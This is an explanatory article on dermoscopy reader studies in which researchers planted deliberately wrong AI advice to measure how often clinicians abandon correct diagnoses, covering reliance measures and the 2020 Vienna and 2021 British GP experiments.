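# Deliberately wrong AI advice in skin lesion reader studies

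## How a planted-error experiment works

Dermoscopy is the examination of a skin lesion through a magnifying, specially lit lens that shows structures invisible to the naked eye. Doctors use it mainly to catch melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells that can closely resemble an ordinary mole (nevus). Because dermoscopy produces an image, it suits image classifiers, programs that learn from thousands of labelled photographs to diagnose new ones. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 19 comparisons and remark that classifiers in this literature frequently match or surpass dermatologists. Researchers have since begun to study how doctors work with these programs, and in particular what doctors do when the program is wrong.

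Researchers mostly study the effects of deliberately wrong AI advice with reader studies, experiments in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images. The researchers know the true diagnosis of each image, usually because a pathologist has examined the tissue, so scoring is easy. Reader studies are less realistic than clinical practice because their lesions have "already been selected, cropped, and confirmed" (*Man, Machine, or Both?*, 2026), whereas clinicians see unselected lesions under imperfect light.

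A planted error is wrong AI advice that researchers put into a reader study on purpose, whereas a natural error is a mistake that a real classifier makes by itself. Three experiments on skin lesions have used planted errors, one from Vienna (2020), one from Britain (2021) and one from Germany (2025). The AI does not have to exist. The British survey, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, gave general practitioners the output of a fictitious tool.

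Participants in these studies either classify a lesion as benign or malignant, which is the simpler task, or choose among several named diagnoses. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, set the first task using only pictures of melanomas and nevi, and the German experiment used a slider that ran from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) set the second, with images from seven categories, among them melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that arises from a different cell type than melanoma) and dermatofibroma (a harmless fibrous lump). Accuracy figures from the two tasks are not comparable, because a doctor who mistakes a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma makes an error in the seven-way task but not in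 the two-way task, where both count as malignant.

### The two steps and their eight outcomes

The participant looks at an image and gives a first answer. The AI advice then appears as a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with a confidence figure, a mark on a slider, or a percentage for each possible diagnosis (multiclass probabilities). The participant can then revise the first answer, and the experimenter records the final one.

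Psychologists used this arrangement, which they called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people long before it was applied to AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies on how well people rely on AI advice and found a procedure of this kind in 20 of them. Twenty of the 22 also had laypeople as participants, so experiments with practising clinicians are fairly rare in this literature.

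The steps need not follow each other immediately. Maron and colleagues had dermatologists assess the whole set of images without AI, then go through it again with their own earlier answer and the classifier's diagnosis on the screen. With a gap like this, dermatologists may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) set these out systematically as "reliance patterns" in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. The codes below list the three events in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

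| Code | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | The advice confirmed a correct diagnosis |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | The participant dropped a correct diagnosis that the AI supported |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | The participant held on to a correct diagnosis against wrong advice |
| **100** | **right** | **wrong** | **wrong** | **The participant abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice** |
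| 011 | wrong | right | right | The participant corrected an error after correct advice |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | The participant kept an error in spite of correct advice |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | The participant found the correct diagnosis in spite of wrong advice |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | The participant was wrong throughout |

A planted-error experiment is designed to detect pattern 100. Different papers call this pattern "incorrect AI reliance", "detrimental over-reliance", "misuse", or "over-reliance".

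The standard reliance measures leave out half of the table. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, drop the four patterns in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. They argue that when the advice repeats what the participant already thinks, the final answer doesn't show whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In any case, dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues practically never changed an answer that the classifier shared. But the argument for dropping these patterns depends on there being only two possible answers, so that two wrong answers must be the same. With seven diagnoses to choose from, a clinician can say nevus and the AI dermatofibroma when the lesion is a melanoma. Both are wrong, but they disagree, so the clinician might well think again.

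### The measures

Write N100 for the number of cases that follow pattern 100, and likewise for the others. The switch rate is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the final answer is wrong:

Switch rate = N100 / (N100 + N101)

Schemmer and colleagues define relative self-reliance as the share of the same cases in which the participant stays correct:

Relative self-reliance = N101 / (N100 + N101) = 1 − switch rate

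Relative AI reliance, also theirs, concerns the cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice. It is the share in which the participant ends up correct:

Relative AI reliance = N011 / (N010 + N011)

The net change in accuracy takes in every case, including those that the participant first got wrong:

Net change in accuracy = (correct final answers − correct first answers) / all cases

An invented example shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose clinicians classify 100 lesions as benign or malignant, and the AI advice is wrong on every one. Their first answer is correct in 60 cases. After seeing the advice, they switch to the wrong answer in 15 of these and to the correct answer in 2 of the other 40. The switch rate is 15/60, or 25%, and relative self-reliance is 75%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 47%, a net change of minus 13 percentage points. Relative AI reliance is undefined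 here because the advice is never right.

Other papers would report the same 100 cases differently. Raees and Papangelis describe a "switch fraction", the share of all decisions that people change after seeing advice, for better or worse, which is 17% here. They also describe an older method that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, regardless of what the participant thought beforehand. That method gives 53%, but the clinicians had already got 38 of those 53 cases wrong without help. Studies record a first answer mainly so that they can identify such cases. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason, which is that it matters whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a correct decision or whether that person could not have solved the case alone.

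Some studies publish only the accuracy before and after wrong advice. Dividing the loss in accuracy by the starting accuracy gives a minimum for the switch rate. In the example, that is 13/60, or about 22%, which is below the true 25% because the 2 recovered cases offset 2 of the 15 lost ones. The net change also depends on the starting accuracy. If the same clinicians had first got 80 of the 100 cases right and again abandoned a quarter of those answers, they would have lost 20 cases instead of 15. Experts have more correct answers to lose, so their accuracy can fall further than novices' at the same switch rate.

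A switch rate is more informative alongside relative AI reliance. In a task with two possible answers, the switch rate measures how often people give way to an AI that contradicts them when it is wrong, and relative AI reliance measures how often they do so when it is right. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87%, which the paper takes as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the corresponding switch rate is 28.1% (derived, meaning calculated from the published figure), and relative AI reliance in the same group was 29.59%. These participants usually kept their own answers when the AI disagreed, and they gave way about as often to wrong advice as to right advice, so it is hard to see in the two figures that they could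 tell one from the other.

Experiments with a slider allow a finer measure, the weight of advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, whose procedure the German experiment took as its model, define it as

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A participant who starts at 30 on a 100-point scale, sees advice at 80 and moves to 50 has a weight of advice of 20/50, or 0.4. A value of 0 means the participant did not move, and 1 means the participant adopted the advice fully. The measure includes shifts too small to change the diagnosis, so a group can have a clearly positive weight of advice and a switch rate near zero.

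### Why researchers plant errors

A good classifier makes few errors, which leaves few cases for studying their effects. Maron and colleagues built a classifier that was right on 81.9% of the test images, compared with 65.0% for the twelve dermatologists working unaided. Each dermatologist had about 94 usable cases, but the dermatologist was right and the classifier wrong in only about 10 of them, or roughly 120 across the whole study (derived). All of the study's findings about dermatologists abandoning correct answers come from those cases. Planting errors lets the researcher choose how many there will be.

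Natural errors are also not a random sample of lesions. Cino and colleagues trained five neural networks on a large public collection of dermoscopic images and tested each network only on images it had not seen in training. All five networks got 823 images wrong, compared with the 0 or so to 3 expected if errors fell at random. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then assessed 190 of these images and 80 that all five networks had got right. Their assessments were correct for 29.6% of the images the networks had got wrong and 66.2% of the others.

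That contrast is extreme because it compares pictures that every network missed with pictures that none missed. The pattern is milder for a single classifier. In the data of Maron and colleagues, the dermatologists' first answer was right in about 56% of the cases that the classifier got wrong and about 67% of those it got right (both derived from rounded shares). Even this smaller difference complicates any study of natural errors, because doctors who do badly on images that a classifier misreads may have followed its advice or may have found the images difficult. Cino and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier study. Counting only cases with a correct first answer reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a correct first answer to a hard image may be hesitant and easily changed. If the researcher picks at random which images will carry wrong advice, as in the German experiment,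 wrong advice is no longer linked to difficulty.

Some experiments fall between using an AI's natural errors and inventing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues used a real classifier's own errors. It was right 86% of the time, but they chose the hotel reviews so that half of the advice each participant saw was wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the average answer of about 50 people as the "AI" advice and shifted it at random along the scale, partly to make it less accurate. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI, and the reviewers warn that people may not treat such a system as they would a real one.

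### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. It usually appears in the data as pattern 100, and Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, measure it by comparing the odds of pattern 100 with those of pattern 101. But pattern 100 does not show why a person followed the AI. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors have no detectable pattern, the best policy is always to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. The dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues had learnt beforehand that their classifier was about 80% accurate, well above their own accuracy without it. Someone in that position who gives up a correct answer ends up wrong on the case but may still have acted sensibly on what they knew.

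Anchoring is the tendency for the first judgment or value a person meets to influence their later judgment. The AI's answer can be the anchor when it appears together with the image. In the two-step procedure, participants commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and this commitment can make them less likely to change it. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call this effect self-anchoring bias. They pooled six studies, none on skin lesions, in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, heart traces, endoscopy videos and other material. When the AI's advice contradicted their first answer, these clinicians kept that answer in 72% of cases. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they kept the error more often than they corrected it. Anchoring could explain these figures, but they would fit equally well if clinicians had examined the case carefully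 and found the advice unconvincing.

The switch rate in a two-step experiment therefore reflects clinicians' opposing tendencies to follow the AI's advice and to keep their first answer. It may well understate how often the same wrong advice would mislead clinicians who saw it before forming a view. To separate the two tendencies, a researcher has to vary whether the clinician or the AI answers first.

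## The Vienna experiment of 2020

The earliest of the three planted-error experiments is a small part of *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, a *Nature Medicine* paper by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020). They mainly wanted to know which form of AI output helps doctors most. They then made the most helpful form wrong on purpose. In a blog post about the work, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler recall that they started with the comparison of forms, and that comments from the journal's reviewers and editor led them to add other scenarios, including one with "rogue" AI.

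Both experiments ran on the same website. The comparison of forms was open from 29 May 2019 to 15 January 2020 and had 302 participants, whom the paper calls raters. The faulty-AI test followed immediately and ran until 18 February 2020 with 155 raters.

### The task, the classifier and the raters

Raters looked at a dermoscopic image of a pigmented lesion and chose one of seven diagnoses. Three count as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a combined category of actinic keratoses (scaly patches from sun damage) and intraepithelial carcinomas (cancers still confined to the top layer of the skin). The four benign diagnoses are nevi, dermatofibromas, vascular lesions, and a category for harmless growths of the skin's surface cells, such as seborrheic keratoses. More than 95% of pigmented lesions in clinical practice fall into one of these seven categories, according to *Analysis of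 Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020).

The comparison of forms used images from a public test set of 1,511, most of which came from the dermatology department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Pathologists had examined the tissue in 786 cases. For most of the others, the diagnosis was based either on the lesion not changing over more than a year and a half of repeated imaging (458 cases) or on expert agreement in a straightforward case (260). The researchers left out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, so the set contains fewer borderline cases than a clinic would see.

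The classifier was a ResNet34, a type of image-recognition network with 34 layers. Tschandl and colleagues took a version already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. For each new image, the network outputs a percentage for each of seven diagnoses. It was 80.3% accurate on the public test set, which was better than most of the human raters in an earlier comparison and put it in the top quarter of the algorithms that other teams had built with the same images.

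The website, DermaChallenge, presents diagnosis as a game. Rinner and colleagues describe levels of rising difficulty and a leaderboard where players can compare scores. The Vienna group recruited raters through the mailing lists and social media posts of the International Society of Dermoscopy. Anyone with a valid email address could register. Raters reported their own profession and chose one of five levels of dermoscopy experience, from less than one year to more than ten years.

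Nobody directly checked the experience that raters claimed, so each rater first had to complete three short screening tasks. They sorted ten lesions into the seven categories, separated melanomas from other lesions, and did the same for seborrheic keratoses. Tschandl and colleagues used the results to check that raters' skill matched their claimed experience. In the comparison of forms of support, they also excluded any test with a score below chance and counted only each rater's first five tests, so that raters who took many tests would not dominate the results.

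The 302 raters in that study came from 41 countries. They included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners.

### How raters used ordinary advice

Each test in the comparison of forms consisted of 28 images, four from each category. The rater diagnosed them first without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

- the classifier's percentage for each of the seven diagnoses (multiclass probabilities)
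- a single percentage for the chance that the lesion was malignant
- a set of similar-looking images with known diagnoses
- percentages that showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis

With the classifier's multiclass probabilities, raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The classifier alone correctly identified 77.7% of lesions, averaged across the seven categories. The human percentages also improved accuracy, but the malignancy figure and the similar images did not. A rater can't tell from a malignancy figure of 84% whether the lesion is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma, and raters took more than three times as long to use the similar images as the percentages. Tschandl and colleagues therefore used only multiclass probabilities in their later test of faulty AI.

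In the comparison of forms, where raters saw the classifier's real output, right or wrong, those with less than a year of experience changed their first answer in 26.0% of cases on average, and those with more than ten years in 14.7%. Less experienced raters also gained more accuracy, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.18), so experience explains only about 3% of the variation in gain (derived). The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* found a similar pattern with a newer classifier and images from the same test set. Accuracy improved by 17% among the least competent clinicians, 12% in the middle group and 6% among the most competent.

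Raters also changed their answers less often when they were confident, which Tschandl and colleagues inferred from speed rather than by asking them. An answer counted as confident if the rater gave it faster than their own average, and as not confident if slower. By this measure, raters changed 14.7% of their confident answers and 37.5% of the others. When the classifier contradicted experts, they changed their diagnosis in 29.8% of cases if they were confident (confidence interval 14.1% to 45.4%) and 53.9% if they were not (33.2% to 74.7%). There were only 15 of these experts and the intervals are wide, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The least experienced raters tended to accept contradictory advice even when they had answered quickly.

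Answering speed is a reasonable but limited proxy for confidence. Rinner and colleagues used a similar measure in their own study on DermaChallenge and found that experts were right on 74.1% of their faster answers and 55.6% of their slower ones. But people also answer quickly when a lesion is easy. If confident experts rarely follow the classifier, it may be because they trust themselves or because the lesion is easy to diagnose, and answering time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

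Experts gained 13.4 percentage points from the classifier when they were not confident, but had no measurable gain when they were confident (−0.7 points). Tschandl and colleagues therefore suggest that an expert who is confident of a diagnosis should ignore the AI or not use it at all.

The classifier's percentages also influenced raters. Raters who changed their answer almost always switched to the classifier's top diagnosis. When they kept an answer that the classifier contradicted, the classifier had usually ranked that answer second or third. They were also more likely to switch when the classifier gave its top diagnosis a much higher percentage than theirs. A chart in the paper shows 685 disagreements in which the rater adopted the classifier's top diagnosis and 628 in which the rater did not, so raters switched to it about 52% of the time (derived). That figure includes both good and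 bad advice. The classifier was usually right when it disagreed with a rater, so many of these changes were improvements.

### How the researchers made the advice wrong

Tschandl and colleagues write that an AI system might mislead doctors in practice if it is given images unlike those it was trained on or, less probably, if someone tampers with an image to fool it. They simulated such failures by editing the classifier's output. When the classifier gave its highest percentage to the true diagnosis, they switched the percentages so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest one. Raters then saw the altered percentages in the usual display.

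The invented figures below show the effect on a melanoma, assuming that the researchers simply exchanged two of the seven values.

| Diagnosis | Classifier's output | Altered output |
|---|---|---|
| **Melanoma (true)** | **78%** | **2%** |
| Nevus | 14% | 14% |
| Benign keratinocytic lesion | 3% | 3% |
| **Dermatofibroma** | **2%** | **78%** |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1% | 1% |
| Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma | 1% | 1% |
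| Vascular lesion | 1% | 1% |

This exchange gives the wrong diagnosis the probability that the classifier had assigned to the right one, and it pushes the true diagnosis far down the list. Raters in the comparison of forms mostly kept a contradicted answer when the classifier ranked it second or third, and altered output would often remove that support. But a diagnosis picked at random may not fit the lesion at all. A doctor who sees an obvious melanoma and reads "dermatofibroma, 78%" may decide that the program has malfunctioned. The results do not show which effect was stronger.

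A batch in the faulty-AI test contained seven images with the classifier's real output (one per diagnosis), two with altered output, and eight from a telemedicine study. Patients in Queensland at high risk of skin cancer had taken the telemedicine images of their own lesions, and none showed a melanoma. On this count, two of the 17 images, or about 12% (derived), had deliberately wrong output. The wording in the Methods could also mean two altered images per diagnosis, but two in total is the plainer reading.

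Images with regular output could also carry wrong advice, because the researchers did not correct the classifier's natural errors. The results for "regular" advice therefore describe an ordinary, fallible classifier. Nobody told the raters where the images came from. In the comparison of forms, they also had no prior information about the classifier's accuracy, unlike the dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues.

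### What happened to accuracy

Compared with working alone, the median rater's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with regular AI advice and fell by 6.3 points with altered advice. Both changes were highly statistically significant across the whole group. In their blog post, the researchers call the drop "a bit scary".

The loss was smaller than the gain. If the two medians are treated as averages, the AI would have to be faulty on more than about 60% of images to do more harm than good (derived as 9.5 / (9.5 + 6.3)). This is a rough guide, because raters would probably stop following an AI that was wrong so often.

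Tschandl and colleagues report that raters at every level of experience were susceptible. The table gives the number of raters in each group, using the labels from the paper's charts.

| Experience with dermoscopy | Comparison of forms | Faulty-AI test, regular advice | Faulty-AI test, altered advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 49 | 65 | 63 |
| More than 1 year | 45 | 30 | 29 |
| More than 3 years | 110 | 29 | 29 |
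| More than 5 years | 83 | 17 | 17 |
| More than 10 years | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Total (derived) | 302 | 155 | 152 |

The paper's caption also gives 155 raters for altered advice, but the group sizes in the chart add up to 152. The other three may have given no valid answer on an altered image, which could easily happen if each batch had only two such images.

Beginners were 42% of the raters in the faulty-AI test and 16% in the comparison of forms (both percentages are derived). The overall medians therefore come from a less experienced group than the 302 raters whose use of ordinary advice the paper analyses in detail.

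The paper's abstract states that faulty AI can mislead clinicians of all levels, "including experts". The evidence for raters with more than ten years of experience comes from 14 people. If each completed one batch, they saw 28 altered images in total (derived). The significance tests cover all raters together, and the main text contains no separate test for the experts. The chart supports the claim that experts are not immune, but it provides too little data to estimate how much accuracy they lose or whether they lose less than beginners.

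Individual scores were also coarse. If a rater answered both altered images in a single batch, their score could change only by 0, 50 or 100 points in either direction. The median loss could be as small as 6.3 points only because some raters completed several batches.

### The switch rate that the paper does not give

The loss of 6.3 points is a net change in accuracy. The main text does not give a switch rate for altered advice, meaning the share of initially correct answers that raters abandoned. Suppose a rater sees 16 images with altered advice over several batches, and is right on ten before seeing the advice and nine after. The net loss is one in 16, or 6.3 points. The rater may have abandoned one correct answer and changed nothing else, for a switch rate of 10%, or abandoned three and corrected two earlier mistakes, for a switch rate of 30%.

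The comparison of forms makes the lower figure more likely, because raters there almost always changed to the classifier's top diagnosis. If they did the same in the faulty-AI test, very few can have moved from a wrong answer to the right one, since the top diagnosis on an altered image was always wrong. Nearly all of the net loss would then come from raters who abandoned correct answers.

On that assumption, the switch rate was roughly 10% (derived), which is the median loss of 6.3 points divided by 63.6%, the unaided accuracy in the comparison of forms. The estimate is rough because that accuracy comes from different raters and partly different images. The switch rate across all cases would also be higher if a minority of raters lost much more than the median.

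Ten per cent is surprisingly low next to the 52% of disagreements in which raters switched to the classifier's ordinary output. The gap may exist partly because many of those raters were wrong to begin with and had less reason to defend their answers. Raters may also have noticed that some of the randomly chosen diagnoses made no sense. Or the 10% estimate may be too low. Testing these explanations would require the individual answers.

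The research group has published some of the human ratings from the *Nature Medicine* paper. Tschandl, in *The HAM10000 dataset*, lists a file of them with answers before and after each of the four kinds of support. The description does not mention the faulty-AI test. The file might be enough to calculate how often raters gave up a correct answer when the classifier made a natural error, but, judging by its description, not how often they did so when the error was planted.

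Other studies give an idea of what the missing figure would be. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets, not including the Vienna data, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy, and spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. When people were right and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer in 80% of cases and switched in the other 20% (derived). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases.

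These figures should not be applied to the Vienna raters. People in the pooled data gave way to 20% of wrong contradictions and 34% of right ones, so to less than 34% overall, while the Vienna raters gave way to about 52% in the comparison of forms. The Vienna raters were evidently more willing to follow the AI, perhaps because choosing among seven diagnoses is harder than the two-way choices in most of the other tasks, or because they saw the classifier's confidence as percentages.

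### Trust as an explanation

Tschandl and colleagues explain their results by arguing that raters must trust the AI to benefit from it, and that raters who trust it will also follow it when it is faulty. A Medical University of Vienna press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Study illustrates huge potential of human, artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine*, says that less experienced raters trusted the AI more.

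Neither experiment measured trust directly. The researchers inferred it from raters changing their answers, so the inferred trust is not independent evidence of why they changed them. Raters who found the task difficult may have had good reason to follow the classifier.

If trust in the AI explains both the benefit and the harm, the raters who gained most from regular advice should have lost most with altered advice. This could be tested, because the faulty-AI test collected answers with both kinds of advice from almost every rater, but the main text does not report whether the gains and losses were related. It also does not break down the losses by confidence, so it is unclear whether experts would have avoided most of the harm by following the suggested rule and ignoring the AI whenever they felt sure.

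The setting probably affected how carefully people weighed the advice. In the comparison of forms of advice, raters took an average of 5.6 seconds to diagnose an image without help and 4.6 seconds with multiclass probabilities. In the study by Rinner and colleagues, DermaChallenge moved on to the next image after 25 seconds. The researchers list this limit and the lack of liability for a wrong diagnosis as differences from real telemedicine. A doctor with a patient in the room can look again, ask how long the lesion has been there, or order a biopsy. Players in that study could also check their answers against the correct diagnoses after each round. If the faulty-AI test offered the same review, people who played several batches could have learnt that the advice was sometimes badly wrong and become more careful.

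A lost correct answer also does not always mean harm to a patient, since a rater who switches from one cancer to another still believes the lesion is malignant. If every wrong diagnosis was equally likely to be picked, altered advice pointed to a benign diagnosis for two-thirds of malignant lesions and to a malignant diagnosis for half of benign lesions (both derived). Only a benign diagnosis of a malignant lesion could lead a doctor to leave a cancer untreated, and raters may have been more wary of that error. In the comparison of forms, those who saw a single malignancy figure tended to change from a benign to a malignant diagnosis once it passed a threshold of less than 25%. Raters this cautious would probably accept a false alarm more easily than false reassurance, but the published loss of 6.3 points covers both.

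## The British general practitioner survey of 2021

In Britain, a person worried about a mole usually sees a general practitioner (GP) first, and the GP decides whether to refer them to a specialist. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues tested how GPs respond to wrong AI advice and published the results in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), which they call a pilot study. Like the Vienna group, they do not report a switch rate, but their published statistics are detailed enough to calculate one.

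### Ten lesions and an invented AI

Fifty GPs completed the online survey between 10 April and 10 May 2020. The researchers recruited them by email, on social media and through a WhatsApp group for GPs in Greater London. The GPs' average age was 34, and 76% had less than five years of experience. In the past year, 70% had not used a dermatoscope, the handheld instrument for dermoscopy, and 4% used one weekly.

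Each GP saw ten lesions in random order. Each picture came with invented patient details that a GP would normally ask about, such as age, how long the lesion had been there, and whether it had changed or bled. The GP chose one of seven diagnoses: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign, or other. The GP also chose a management plan and rated their confidence. The plans were an urgent referral on the National Health Service's two-week pathway for suspected cancer, a routine referral, discharge with advice on when to come back, or something else. The same lesion then appeared again with the AI's diagnosis, and the GP could keep or change each answer.

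Micocci and colleagues do not specify whether the pictures were dermoscopic images or ordinary photographs. Three of them worked for Skin Analytics, whose AI product reads smartphone pictures taken through a dermoscopic lens, according to Innovate UK's *Results of Competition* (2019). That does not establish which kind of picture the GPs saw. The difference matters because most of these GPs would have had little practice with dermoscopic images.

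The AI's diagnosis was correct for eight lesions. Five of these were "everyday cases", which the researchers considered easy to interpret. The other three were "cases with uncertainties", where the picture was hard to read or the skin had a biopsy mark. For the remaining two lesions, the diagnosis was deliberately wrong, with a melanoma labelled benign and a benign lesion labelled melanoma. The GPs learnt only from an email after the survey that some of the diagnoses had been wrong.

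### What the advice did to diagnoses and plans

The table gives the published percentages of correct answers before and after the advice.

| Lesions | Correct diagnosis | Correct management plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases, correct advice (5) | 73.6% → 86.8% | 82.4% → 90% |
| Uncertain cases, correct advice (3) | 37.5% → 54% | 44% → 62.5% |
| **Planted errors (2)** | **46% → 22%** | **54% → 25%** |
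| Benign lesion called melanoma | 32% → 10% | 32% → 4% |
| Melanoma called benign | 60% → 34% | 76% → 46% |

The published figures for uncertain cases are simple averages of the results for benign and malignant lesions, although two of the three lesions were benign. If every answer counts equally, correct diagnoses rose from 28% to 50% (derived), a larger gain than the published one.

GPs chose the right plan for the melanoma more often than the right diagnosis. A GP who mistakes a melanoma for another skin cancer can still refer the patient urgently. The plans are therefore closer than the diagnoses to what would happen to a patient, and the planted error had a large effect on them. Before the advice, 12 of the 50 GPs had the wrong plan for the melanoma, and afterwards 27 did (both counts derived).

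Average confidence rose from 60% to 65.7% on the two altered lesions, where the AI was wrong, but the change was not statistically significant. Micocci and colleagues suggest that most GPs followed the wrong advice even though it did not fully reassure them. The averages combine GPs who switched with those who did not, so they don't show how confident the switchers were.

### Working out the switch rate

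The accuracy figures give only the net loss, but the researchers also published the results of McNemar's test, which can be used to calculate how many correct answers GPs changed to wrong ones and how many errors they corrected.

McNemar's test compares two yes-or-no results from the same people, in this case whether an answer was correct before and after the advice. It ignores answers that were right both times or wrong both times. If the advice had no effect, about as many answers should go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. With *b* for the losses and *c* for the recoveries, the test statistic is

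χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The 1 in the formula is a continuity correction, an adjustment that makes the test more cautious when the counts are small.

Fifty GPs each diagnosed two altered lesions, giving 100 answers. Correct diagnoses fell from 46 to 22, so 24 more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The published statistic of 22.04 matches the formula's result if 24 answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right (23² / 24). If 25 had changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the result would be 20.35, and more changes in both directions would lower it further. The GPs therefore abandoned 24 of their 46 correct diagnoses, a switch rate of 52% (derived).

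The same method can be applied to the management plans. The number of correct plans fell from 54 to 25, and the published statistic of 25.29 is consistent with 30 plans changing from correct to incorrect and one changing from incorrect to correct. The derived switch rate is therefore 30 of 54, or 56%.

The statistics for the individual lesions allow a further breakdown. All the figures below are derived.

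| Planted error | Correct first answers | Abandoned | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: benign lesion called melanoma | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Diagnosis: melanoma called benign | 30 | 13 | 43% |
| **Diagnosis: both lesions** | **46** | **24** | **52%** |
| Plan: benign lesion called melanoma | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Plan: melanoma called benign | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| **Plan: both lesions** | **54** | **30** | **56%** |

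Some of the paper's statistics appear to be misprinted. For example, it gives a test statistic of 11.7 for the melanoma diagnosis, but a net loss of 13 answers can't produce more than 11.08. This doesn't affect the 52% switch rate, because the net loss alone gives a minimum of 24/46. The test statistic only adds that no recoveries were hidden behind the net loss. Sampling error is a bigger concern, because with 46 answers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 66% (derived, treating the answers as independent).

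GPs might also have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as taking a second look at the picture. As a rough check, the same arithmetic can be applied to the eight lesions with correct advice. GPs dropped only 11 of 226 correct diagnoses when the AI agreed with them, or about 5% (derived). These lesions were not the same as the altered ones, but second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 5% and 52%.

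### Whether the GPs could tell good advice from bad

When GPs were wrong at first and the AI was right, they corrected 40 of 66 diagnoses on everyday cases and 37 of 108 on uncertain cases (derived). Relative AI reliance was therefore 61% on everyday cases, 34% on the harder, uncertain cases, and 44% overall. The GPs yielded to the AI's advice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. These totals give no sign that they could tell right advice from wrong, but a fair comparison would require both kinds of advice on the same lesions.

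The British switch rate is much higher than the roughly 10% estimated for the Vienna raters. Most of the British participants were inexperienced generalists, but the advice also differed. The British researchers chose their two errors by hand and said the cases were realistic, whereas the random errors in Vienna could be absurd. The Vienna estimate is also much less certain, so the two rates are a poor basis for judging how much more easily GPs are misled than dermatologists.

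GPs were more willing to accept a false alarm than false reassurance, especially in their plans, which fits the rules they work under. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets clinical standards in England, expects a GP to make an urgent referral if the chance of cancer is 3% or more. Micocci and colleagues point out that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma made up only 6.5% of urgent skin referrals in 2019/20, so referring a harmless lesion is routine. A GP who is fairly sure that a lesion is benign and then sees an AI call it melanoma has a good reason to refer the patient. The study counts that referral as a wrong plan, though it may be sensible under a 3% threshold.

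The opposite error is harder to defend. A GP who drops an urgent referral because an AI calls the lesion benign has to believe that the AI's answer lowers the chance of cancer to below 3%. The survey gave the GPs little basis for trusting an AI they had never used that much. Yet of the 38 who had the right plan for the melanoma, 16 (42%) abandoned it. This is probably the study's most important result for patient safety, even though it comes from a single picture.

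### The resilience index

Micocci and colleagues also wanted to know which GPs could withstand wrong advice. They gave each GP a score based on signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people separate a signal from noise. The usual formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A "hit" is a wrong answer that the GP corrects after seeing the wrong advice, and a "false" is a correct answer that the GP abandons. The researchers classed GPs with a score above zero as resilient. Five GPs (10%) were resilient on diagnosis and seven (14%) on management.

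The paper's abstract describes this result as only 10% of the GPs being "able to correctly disagree" with the AI. However, 17 GPs (34%) still diagnosed the melanoma correctly after the AI had called it benign, so the other 90% did not all follow the wrong advice. Since there were no recoveries, all 17 had been right from the start. Across both lesions, GPs kept 22 of their 46 correct diagnoses, a relative self-reliance of 48% (derived).

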